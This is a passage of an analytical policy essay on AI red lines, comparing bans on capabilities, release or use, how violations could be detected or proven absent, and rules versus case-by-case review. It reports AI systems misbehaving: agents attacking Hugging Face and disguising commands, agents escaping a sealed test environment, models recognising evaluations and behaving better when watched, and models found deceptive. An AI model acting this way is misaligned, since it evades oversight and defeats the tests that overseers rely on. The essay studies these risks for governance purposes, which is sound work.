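Automated research is harder to divide into safe and unsafe kinds. The Beijing scientists recommended automating model evaluations, with human oversight, so that testing could keep pace with development. A system that can design a good experiment on deception can probably also design one that makes the next model more capable. Anthropic's 14-day wait exempts safety and security research, so someone has to decide which projects qualify, even though the same result may serve both safety and capabilities.

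### Banning the ability, the act or the release

Instead of banning a capability or a behaviour, a government could ban only the release of a dangerous model. A developer could then keep and internally use a model that can break into a bank.

A ban on the capability intervenes earliest of these, which suits irreversible harms. But a model's capabilities can change without retraining. The UK AI Security Institute raised a leading model's score on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by giving it better tools and instructions. A developer could therefore sell a model that complied with the ban, and a customer could later make it illegal in the same way.

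A ban on release, which resembles ordinary product regulation, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said that an internal research model with reduced safeguards was mainly responsible, and no customer had access to it. Release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can easily remove such a model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In 2025 the institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous skill that one company kept to itself could be widely available within a year.

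Whether it is best to ban a capability, its release or its use probably depends on the red line. Help with CBRN weapons mostly becomes dangerous when outsiders have access, so a ban on releasing capable models without strong safeguards would address most of the risk and let vetted biologists keep using them. A ban on unauthorized intrusion would allow defensive work, but it would also have to apply to a developer's own tests. A ban on the capability itself makes most sense for systems that could survive their operator's attempts to shut them down, because few people have a legitimate use for one. The individual skills, such as renting servers and copying files, are ordinary, so the ban would have to cover the combination. Developers would have to test for that combination in a sealed environment, and OpenAI's agents escaped from such an environment in July.

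## How could anyone tell that a red line has been crossed, or prove that it will not be?

After an AI system misbehaves, an investigator has to decide whether what it did was forbidden. A regulator who must approve a system before release has a harder job, because watching a system can't prove that it will never do something forbidden. Both jobs depend on how precisely the rule is worded.

### Wording a rule that people can test

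In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors want a red line to have three properties. Clarity means the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and plainly offends social norms. Universality means the rule applies equally across contexts, countries and times.

Several of the nine proposed red lines lack clear boundaries that apply everywhere. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, so a chatbot's sentence about a politician could be legal in one country and illegal in another. Countries also disagree about which groups discrimination law should protect. Even the rule against physically attacking people may need an exception for military systems.

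Russell and his co-authors add that compliance should be difficult, or at least require more than a simple filter on a system's output. They hope the rules will push developers towards better safety engineering, whereas a filter leaves the underlying system unchanged.

In a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell explained why he would start with extreme behaviours. He said that nobody can prove a system "safe" because the word is too general and its meaning depends on context and culture, but that some behaviours are so unsafe that people can define them reasonably clearly. He also wanted limits that politicians could defend against heavy lobbying.

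*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes a way to draft such limits. Policymakers and experts agree on one boundary where a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another where it is definitely unacceptable. They then work through the cases between the two until the remaining ambiguity is negligible.

Self-replication suits this method fairly well. The cases below are invented.

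| Case | Did a person approve the copy? | Can the operator find and stop it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer schedules a nightly backup of a model's weights | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Hosting software starts more copies of a chatbot when demand rises | Yes, up to a set number | Yes | Acceptable |
| An agent backs up a folder that happens to contain its own weights | Only the backup in general | Yes | Grey |
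| An agent told to keep a website running starts a second copy of itself on the company's servers | No | Yes | Grey |
| An agent installs itself on a stranger's server | No | No | Unacceptable |

A backup therefore doesn't count as a violation if a person approved it. Drafters could settle both grey cases by requiring a person to approve which model is copied, how many copies are made and where they are kept. The agent that backed up the folder would then have broken the rule by accident. That seems harsh, but the developer could prevent such accidents by keeping the weights where agents cannot read them. A harder case is an agent that trains a smaller model to imitate its answers. The smaller model reproduces much of the agent's behaviour without copying any of its weights, so the drafters would have to decide whether imitation counts.

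A red line against power-seeking is much harder to apply. The Beijing scientists' rule forbids a system to increase its power "unduly", and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* raises the question of whether that covers giving a persuasive answer or getting more computing power for a harmless task. The post tentatively suggests forbidding any action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future".

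This wording is easier to test than "unduly", but it also covers a lot of ordinary work. An agent becomes more capable when it installs a programming tool, when its employer gives it a database password, or when it makes money on the trades it was hired to make. An agent could also gain a great deal of power in steps that are each too small to count as substantial. It is harder to judge whether an agent has gained too much power than whether it has copied itself, because power comes in degrees and helps with almost any goal.

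The post's alternative is a list of special cases, which might include an AI changing its own permissions or opening a bank account. This is probably the better choice because a regulator could use it, but it would cover only the methods its drafters had thought of.

### Noticing a violation

Russell wants definitions so clear that software can detect violations automatically. He would also require a detector that users cannot remove, and an off switch. Russell told the US Senate in 2023 that every copy of an open-source model would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator terminate it.

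This seems unlikely to work with software that anyone can modify, since a user who can remove a model's refusals can probably remove its detector too. In the 2024 talk, Russell proposed putting the check in the hardware. He would use proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it obeys certain rules. The chip would run the program only if the proof was present and correct. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so no central authority would have to certify each program. But somebody would first have to find the proofs, and manufacturers would have to build the check into the world's AI chips.

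Automatic detection works best against systems that do not hide what they are doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disguised some of their commands.

### Who has to prove what

Russell would put the burden of proof on developers. This matters most when nobody understands a model well enough to know whether it is safe. A company could not sell such a model if it had to show that the model was safe, but it could if regulators had to show that the model was dangerous.

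The industries he cites as models (nuclear power, aviation and medicines) do not all meet the same standard. Drug regulators decide case by case and put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. They accept evidence from trials on a limited number of patients, and they tolerate known side effects if the benefits are large enough. Nuclear regulation is closer to a red line because the operator must keep the probability of an accident below a fixed limit. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* applies the nuclear approach to AI even where nobody yet knows how to meet the limit, on the grounds that the level of safety should depend on what people need for protection, not on what developers can achieve.

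Russell accepts that this would change how companies build AI. He objects to the phrase "make AI safe" because he thinks it treats AI as something that arrives finished, like an alien spaceship that scientists must then make harmless. He would rather people "make safe AI" by building systems from parts they understand, so that safety follows from the design. He exaggerated when he said in the talk that such systems would not need any testing, since aircraft makers understand their designs very well and still test them. But the claim explains why he puts so little trust in good test results.

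Stuart Russell has also suggested how high the standard might be. In February 2026, he said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). By contrast, he said, some AI companies acknowledge a 10–20% risk of extinction, and some of their engineers had privately told him 60 or 70%. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

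That factor is too high. A 10% risk is a million times the nuclear standard of one in 10 million, a 70% risk is seven million times, and even certain extinction would be only 10 million times. The percentages are also personal guesses, not measured failure rates. But even if they were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still be far above the nuclear standard.

### How much a clean test record shows

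Suppose a system breaks a red line with probability *p* in each test, and the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it passes them all, a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5% likely. The largest remaining value satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). When *n* is large, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

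According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a developer needs 29 tests without a failure to show a failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Showing a rate below one in 10 million takes about 30 million. If each test were a one-hour task for an agent, 10,000 agents in parallel would need about four months. After a single failure, the developer would have to fix the model and start again, because the old results do not automatically apply to the new version.

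Even this would not match the nuclear standard, which limits the risk per year, not per task. At one failure in 10 million tasks, a model that performed a billion tasks a year would break the red line about 100 times annually. To keep the annual risk below one in 10 million, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 10¹⁶ per task, and 3 × 10¹⁶ tests without a failure to show it. Nobody could run that many, so testing alone cannot show that a widely used model meets the standard Russell has in mind.

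Tests are much more informative about common failures than about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared the hypothesis that a model does harm at a certain rate with the hypothesis that it does so half as often. If the higher rate is 1%, 138 prompts that elicit no harm halve the odds that it is the true one. If it is one in 1,000, even 520 such prompts (the size of AdvBench, a public benchmark) reduce the odds by only 23%. Kaur also calculated that if testers can run at most 100,000 prompts, a result with no harm cannot halve the odds for any rate below about one in 72,000.

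Testers can do better by trying harder to make the model fail. Kaur gives an example in which an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, about as much as they would after 4,400 harmless responses on an ordinary benchmark for a one-in-1,000 harm. Kaur works for a security company, which might benefit from that conclusion, but the arithmetic is correct. However, nobody knows the true success rates of an attack against models that would do something catastrophic.

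A dangerous agent may also get many attempts. Suppose evaluators start an agent ten times at the beginning of each of the UK AI Security Institute's four stages of self-replication, and it fails all 40 times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts at individual stages the agent could make while evaluators remain 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of completing all four. The limit is 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The lower figure is often more realistic, because an agent that has stolen a password still has it after the next step fails.

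### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that attackers deliberately violate. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. A developer who tried 30 million random prompts would miss it 97% of the time. But an attacker adjusts the prompt after each refusal instead of choosing at random, and once someone publishes a prompt that works, everyone who copies it may succeed. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore argues that statistical error bounds are not enough, and that a system must behave properly for essentially all human inputs.

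Nobody is close to being able to prove that current AI systems will not cross a red line. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) cites a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. It is probably the best summary of what researchers agree on, since more than 100 people contributed to it, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. Its steering committee included Russell, Bengio and Tegmark, but also a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

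Newer statistical methods help with part of the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when developers can stop looking for new kinds of failure, but its basic version assumes that every input comes independently from the same distribution. The certificate proposed in *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) puts an upper limit on the probability of failure without anyone having to look inside the model, but only for inputs within a stated domain. Both conditions are reasonable for a medical device that always receives the same kind of scan, but a person trying to trick a chatbot will deliberately choose inputs that violate them.

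Models can also notice when they are being tested. Casper and Mindermann report that when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an alignment test in which Claude Opus 4.7 did this in roughly 9% of transcripts. It also notes that when OpenAI trained models not to scheme, they schemed less often but became more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

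It is unclear how much this distorts the results. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test, and in 39% of those in which it did not. If that pattern holds generally, robots will be more dangerous in use than in simulation. But an obvious hazard might make a model both suspect a test and act more carefully, so the suspicion may not explain the difference. Suspicion also did not always make models safer. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response, but guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured it.

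No single measurement can rule out that a model recognises when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring this awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A model that never mentions being tested may still recognise a test. If it does, and behaves better as a result, even 30 million tests without a violation would show only that it rarely misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested.

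### Other kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | That a model can do something dangerous | Abilities the testers failed to bring out, and how likely anyone is to come to harm |
| Safety case | That the evidence supports a particular use, given stated assumptions | Dangers nobody listed, and causes that defeat several safeguards at once |
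| Formal proof | That a program obeys a precise rule for every input | Anything the rule or its mathematical model leaves out |
| Training compute | That a model is very large by the standards of the law | What the model does, and dangerous models trained with less |

Capability tests are best at proving that something is wrong. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. A clean result is much weaker evidence, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers found. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

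A safety case can combine test results with other evidence, such as monitoring and restrictions on what a system can access. Its weak point is often the assumption that safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million attempts. *R-BED* points out that without evidence of independence, a developer can claim only that the joint failure rate is no higher than the lower of the two individual rates, which here is one in 1,000. Correlated failure is a realistic worry because a request disguised as fiction might fool both safeguards.

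*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found the same weakness in attempts to quantify the whole chain of events from an AI model's ability to the eventual harm. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Covering every pair of parameters in a ten-parameter risk model would mean estimating 45 correlations. Risk models also include only the scenarios someone thought of, so many of their estimates are lower bounds, while a red line needs an upper bound. Nobody can check these estimates against experience, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened.

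Formal proof avoids most of these problems, and Russell and his co-authors call it the "gold standard". A proof covers every possible input, including those an attacker would choose. Casper and Mindermann report that current techniques cannot provide strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of frontier models. They are more hopeful about proofs for the ordinary software around a model, including the measures that contain it.

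Some red lines would be easier to prove than others. An engineer might be able to prove that a container program never lets a model's weights leave a building over the network, without understanding the model. The model could still persuade an employee to carry the weights out on a hard drive, but the proof would rule out one of the main routes to self-replication. Advice on weapons is much harder to contain this way, because the dangerous output is text, which the model is built to produce. A proof would need a mathematical definition of dangerous advice, and people have not yet agreed on a definition even in ordinary language.

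Lawmakers have mostly settled for thresholds based on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's law SB 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half its peak speed would take 23 days to reach the EU threshold and nearly eight months to reach California's. A developer therefore knows well in advance whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, but not whether it will pass a test of behaviour.

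Crossing either threshold only brings duties such as assessing risks, so neither is a red line. A European provider can also argue that its model is harmless despite its size. Compute is a sensible way to decide whom to inspect, but it is poor evidence of what an inspection will find. DeepSeek-R1 falls below both thresholds, while a much larger model might never break a rule. The Sanders–Casar bill goes further by using the European threshold to trigger a halt.

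### A ban under another name

If no current system can meet the standard of proof, requiring it amounts to banning them all, which supporters hardly dispute. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks whether developers could prove that today's language models will stay within red lines, and answers "probably they cannot". It adds that a better analysis would probably show that the models do cross them. Russell paraphrases companies as saying that they could not comply with any rule requiring high confidence, and that China would then take over the world.

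Russell answered in the 2024 talk that this "is not the human race's problem", because the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make high-confidence statements. He illustrated the point with a parable in which the early aviation industry gives up on aeroplanes and breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator refuses to certify the birds because in every test they eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the breeders lobby Congress to abolish the rules.

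The parable is a good answer to the claim that a rule is unreasonable if an industry cannot meet it. It does less to show that little would be lost under the rule, because in the story somebody had already flown an aeroplane. Russell is working on AI systems that defer to people because they are uncertain about what people want, but he said it was too early to tell people to use these instead of ChatGPT. He was more optimistic about "formal oracles", AI systems that only choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He thought these would be reasonably easy to prove safe and still very valuable, but they would not replace most of what people now use chatbots for.

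The objection is therefore right about the immediate effect of a strict standard, at least if the standard applied to every red line at once. Regulators could phase it in. They might start by requiring proof that a model cannot copy itself out of its container, since engineers have some idea how to attempt such a proof, and accept weaker evidence on defamation, where mistakes are less serious and courts can award damages. Advice on biological weapons would remain the hardest case, because the possible harm is enormous and nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will never give such advice.

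## Are fixed prohibitions better than case-by-case decisions?

A regulator who cannot get proof that a system is safe still has to decide whether people may use it. A red line always prohibits its use. An official who decides case by case will sometimes approve a dangerous system or reject a safe one. Lawyers and economists argued about this choice long before AI, in disputes over arsenic in drinking water, new medicines and nuclear power.

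### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 miles an hour. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets most of its content afterwards, when a court decides whether a driver was going too fast. Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to work out the right limit in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, because drivers have to guess what a court will think and the court has to decide each dispute.

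Lawmakers write a law once but people apply it many times, so the better choice depends partly on how often the question comes up. Suppose a fixed rule costs 100 to write and 1 each time someone applies it, while a standard that leaves decisions to each case costs 10 to write and 4 each time. After 30 cases, the rule is cheaper overall. On cost alone, a rule suits frequent situations, such as telling users that they are talking to a chatbot, while case-by-case judgement suits frontier models, because companies release few of them and they differ a good deal. Supporters of red lines worry most about frontier models, so they need a reason other than cost to prefer fixed limits.

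Kaplow's second point gives them one. People are more likely to do what the law requires if they can easily find out what that is before they act. A standard works tolerably well for bad driving because a court's decision about one driver guides the others, but it would be of little use against a disaster that left no courts to rule on it.

The distinction between rules and standards is not the same as the one between bans and permissions. The Beijing scientists' ban on "unduly" increasing power is a standard, because someone has to interpret the word before anyone knows what is forbidden. The draft treaty's exemption for training runs below 10²² FLOP is a rule, although it permits something. A licensing official decides about one system at a time, as a judge does, but before anyone uses it. Kaplow also treated the choice between rules and standards as separate from how detailed a law should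 be. A rule can run to many pages, like the EU's conditions for live face recognition. Critics who call fixed limits crude are often objecting to short ones. Drafters can add detail, but that gives companies more wording to argue over.

### Why supporters want fixed lines

Stuart Russell and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped to organise the Global Call, are among the best-known supporters of fixed limits. The main reason for such limits is to prevent irreversible harm. Officials who decide case by case get better by learning from mistakes, just as airlines repair a fault once investigators have traced a plane crash to it. But a permanent loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

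Competition is another reason to prefer fixed prohibitions. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* warns of a "race to the bottom", in which rivals put speed ahead of safety, and proposes red lines as a minimum that none of them could undercut. Rivals can also agree on a simple limit more easily than on a method of weighing risks. If two governments promise only to consider the dangers carefully, neither can show that the other has cheated. A promise never to let software launch a nuclear weapon is easier to check, because an observer has to establish only what happened, not whether it was justified.

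Commercial pressure can gradually weaken case-by-case decisions. If a company's reviewers compare each new system with the last one they approved and accept anything up to 10% riskier, no single approval would look reckless, but after 24 of them the accepted risk could be nearly ten times what it was at the start. To loosen a fixed limit, somebody has to rewrite the text, and outsiders can ask why. Outsiders cannot always prevent the change, though, because a company that sets its own limit can also move it.

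The post also argues to people who are optimistic about AI that developers need the public's trust, and that a serious disaster could block progress for generations. Germany's abandonment of nuclear power after 2011 shows that a frightened public can end an industry. But nuclear power already had strict safety rules when Germany gave it up, so the example also suggests that such rules may not be enough to keep the public's trust.

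### What fixed lines get wrong

A fixed rule catches some harmless cases and misses some harmful ones. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. If regulators labelled every use of AI in hiring, insurance or public benefits "high-risk", software that decides who receives benefits would be in the same class as software that turns scanned forms into text. The risks vary more between tasks within one of these fields than between fields.

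Rules also become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that general-purpose models have split the industry into companies that build, adapt or use a model. A law without these distinctions may make the builder responsible for dangers that only the user could foresee. A law that divides decisions only into "fully automated" and all others would discourage companies from trying new forms of supervision in between. Both objections are to badly drawn categories, and Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that they are not arguing against regulation. As an example of a clear rule helping an industry, they cite the rapid rise in registered drones in the United States after the aviation regulator set requirements for them in 2016.

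For opponents of fixed prohibitions, encryption is the best example of a benefit that a restriction might have prevented. Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the American government once feared encryption would hide criminals from the police. It restricted exports, proposed compulsory "backdoors" and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An official who weighed only the visible harms would have missed most of these benefits. Still, encryption is one technology that turned out well, and its critics never feared that it would escape anyone's control.

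A precise limit is also easier to get around, because people know exactly where it is. A developer facing a cap of 10²⁵ operations can stop at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and have practically the same model. A duty to take reasonable care has no exact threshold, but its vagueness can also deter companies from harmless projects, because they cannot tell how close they are to the limit.

Many governments and companies prefer to manage risks. At the Seoul summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU committed to identifying thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, which leaves developers free to cross them if that mitigation is in place. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (AEI, 2024), from a free-market think tank in Washington, concludes that regulating specific applications case by case would probably control the risks of language models better than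 general rules. It combines rules for particular uses with redress for harm that has already happened. Redress is a reasonable remedy for a wrongly refused loan but not for a pandemic.

Risk management also needs a way to measure risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found no consensus on one. The EU's code of practice tells developers to use the "state of the art" without defining it. Engineers can list how a reactor or an aircraft is likely to fail, but nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose AI model. An official who weighs each system's risks therefore has more discretion and less knowledge than the term "risk assessment" suggests.

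### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle in environmental law supports acting before the evidence is complete, and it has mild and strong versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Russell's demand that developers prove their systems safe is much closer to Wingspread than to Rio.

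Sunstein (2003) accepted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a small chance of disaster can justify a large expense. He rejected the strong version of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a regulator who forbids whatever might be harmful must also forbid the regulation itself. For instance, if a government bans an AI system that designs medicines, some patients may die of diseases the system would have helped to cure.

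Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people notice only some of the risks. They mind losses more than they value gains, assume that nature is benign, and think first of vivid dangers. They also neglect how unlikely a disaster is and overlook the side effects of preventing it. This could explain some of the fear of AI, since a film about killer robots is easier to remember than a medicine nobody discovered. But it doesn't show that the fear is wrong, and the same habits can make people complacent about dangers they have never experienced, such as human extinction. Sunstein cites a collection of case studies in which governments reacted too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos.

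During the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* pointed out that even he had admitted in a book that cost-benefit analysis might not suit irreversible losses. Three years after attacking the principle, he proposed narrower versions of it for such cases in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that people underrate catastrophic losses and that governments should take special precautions against the worst ones. Where a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, he wanted them to buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later.

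An invented example shows the value of keeping an option open. A company has a system that is equally likely to be safe or dangerous and can't be recalled after release. A safe system brings a gain of 10 and a dangerous one a loss of 100, so releasing it now is worth −45 on average. Banning it forever is worth 0. Suppose a year of testing costs 2 and reveals whether the system is safe. The company would then release it only if it was safe, so waiting is worth 5 − 2 = 3 on average, which is better than either immediate release or a permanent ban. Irreversibility is the usual argument for red lines, but here it supports a conditional pause. It would support a permanent ban only if testing would reveal nothing or would itself be too dangerous.

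"Irreversible" also needs a definition, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguished the value of keeping options open from the idea that some losses are different in kind. People who oppose autonomous weapons on principle mean something like the second, and would object just as much if the government could quickly withdraw the weapons.

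Another argument for precaution applies when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* discusses this situation and mentions AI as something people might place in that category. One response is maximin, which means choosing the policy with the best worst case. Writers at Lawfare consider AI a prime example of a technology that calls for it. If the worst result of allowing a system is extinction and the worst result of banning it is a lost industry, maximin favours the ban. However, if a ban might drive development to a secret laboratory, its worst result could also be extinction, and maximin then favours neither policy.

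### A break-even calculation

Someone who is willing to guess the probabilities can compare a ban with a review directly. Let *p* be the share of systems that are dangerous. A reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous system with probability *q*, which causes a loss *L*, and wrongly rejects a safe one with probability *f*, which forgoes a benefit *B*. Under a ban nobody gains or loses anything. Under review, the average loss per system is *p* × *q* × *L*, and the average benefit is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*. The ban does better when

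*p* × *q* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B*.

Suppose 1% of systems are dangerous, and the reviewer approves 5% of the dangerous ones and rejects 10% of the safe ones. The left side is then 0.0005 × *L* and the right side is 0.891 × *B*. The ban is better only if *L* is more than about 1,800 times *B*. If a typical safe system is worth $10 million to society, a dangerous one would have to cost society more than about $18 billion for the ban to be better.

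| Dangerous systems (*p*) | Dangerous ones approved (*q*) | Safe ones rejected (*f*) | A ban is better if *L* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | about 1,800 × *B* |
| 10% | 5% | 10% | about 160 × *B* |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | about 18,000 × *B* |
| 1% | 50% | 10% | about 180 × *B* |
| 1% | 5% | 50% | about 990 × *B* |

Whether a ban is better than case-by-case review depends heavily on how common dangerous systems are and how often reviewers miss them, and much less on how many safe systems they reject. Evidence that models can hide their abilities from testers is therefore much more relevant to the choice than complaints about overcautious regulators.

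The formula assumes that everyone obeys. Suppose some developers would submit to a review but would ignore a ban and work in secret. If they build more than 5% of the dangerous systems, more danger gets through under the ban than under review, and no value of *L* can justify the ban. If those developers would also ignore a review, the ban loses much less of its advantage. When 20% of the dangerous systems escape both policies, the break-even point rises from about 1,800 to about 2,200 times *B*.

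Uncertainty about *p* usually strengthens the case for a ban. A regulator might think there is a 90% chance that only one system in 1,000 is dangerous and a 10% chance that one in ten is. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is about 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the unlikely pessimistic case. So the regulator should act much as if 1% of systems were dangerous, even though she thinks the true figure is probably a tenth of that.

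Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck. People estimating AI risk have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They are right that no government should treat the output as a measurement. But a reviewer who approves a system also relies on some view of how likely it is to be dangerous, and she has to state that view to use the formula.

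An average also hides how the risk grows with repeated decisions. With the numbers in the first row, a reviewer who considers 1,000 systems has a 39% chance of approving at least one dangerous one. A society that can recover from the loss can improve its reviews afterwards, but extinction would also wipe out the benefits of the other systems. Some people respond by treating extinction as infinitely bad, which would justify a ban however small *p* was. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object that infinities tend to produce absurd conclusions. If a ban also had any chance of leading to extinction, the same reasoning would forbid the ban.

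### Resilience in place of restriction

Bans and reviews are both meant to keep dangerous systems out of use. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into reducing the loss, *L*. They call this resilience, which the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. If better defences cut the loss from 5,000 times *B* to 500 times *B*, a ban that was worthwhile under the first row of the table would no longer be worthwhile.

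The restrictions they oppose are mostly forms of nonproliferation, or limits on how many people can obtain powerful AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has been enormously expensive, but it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. In their view, AI has no bottleneck as hard to get around. Knowledge of how to build models is widespread, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. A government that relied on restricting access would have to control more and more of what people publish, and a single leak or a cheaper training method could defeat the restrictions.

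Kapoor and Narayanan would rather pay people to find software flaws, help hospitals and power companies to test their defences, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The internet's history offers some support. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, because for a while teenagers could take down major websites. They also admit that the American government has done little to build resilience, which weakens their comparison. If a government will not fund these defences, a restriction that it is willing to impose may be better.

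*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* does not rule out every restriction, but it calls for a stronger justification the more a measure anticipates harm that has not happened, burdens people who did not cause it, or bypasses the ordinary legislative process. A compute limit passed by Congress would do the first two, while a ban on abuse images would do hardly any of the three. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes the related point that the case for treating AI as normal does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

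Resilience helps less against loss of control, because it assumes that people will still be in charge after the shock. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of the measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligence harder to contain. They still recommend these measures, with caution and a readiness to change course, because they think concentrated power and ordinary misuse are more likely dangers. They doubt that a compromise would work, because open release, which they think strengthens defenders, spreads the danger in Russell's view.

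### Between a ban and a free hand

An if-then commitment is a promise of a restriction that takes effect only if a model reaches a dangerous capability threshold. For example, a company might promise that if tests show its model can guide a novice through making a virus, it will not release the model until filters block such requests and the weights are hard to steal. People who disagree about *p* can accept the same commitment. A sceptic expects the condition never to be met, so the promise seems to require nothing, while a pessimist gets a restriction when it is needed.

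An if-then commitment works only if somebody notices in time that its condition has been met. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months and a company tests for it every six. The ability can grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the company would have to set its trigger at about a third of the level it considers dangerous. The commitment is also weak if it describes the required safeguards with words such as "adequate". The trigger can be a precise rule, but the safeguards are then a standard, and in a voluntary commitment the company interprets it.

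Licensing moves that judgement to a government official, and the developer must wait for an answer. A strict licence can do better than both a lenient review and a ban. Suppose 1% of all systems are still dangerous, and a licensing body approves only 1% of those but also rejects half the safe ones. By the same arithmetic, the lenient review is best if *L* is below 990 times *B*, the strict licence is best between 990 and 4,950 times, and a ban is best above that. A good licensing system therefore removes much of the case for a ban. However, nobody has shown that a regulator could approve so few of the dangerous systems, given how poorly tests detect rare or hidden behaviour.

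Narayanan and Kapoor also object that malicious developers can ignore licences and that honest small developers may be unable to afford them. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, many products will depend on the same model, so a single flaw can affect them all, as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This last objection is stronger against a licence meant to prevent a superintelligence from taking over than against one for software that controls a reactor, because few people doubt that reactors can melt down.

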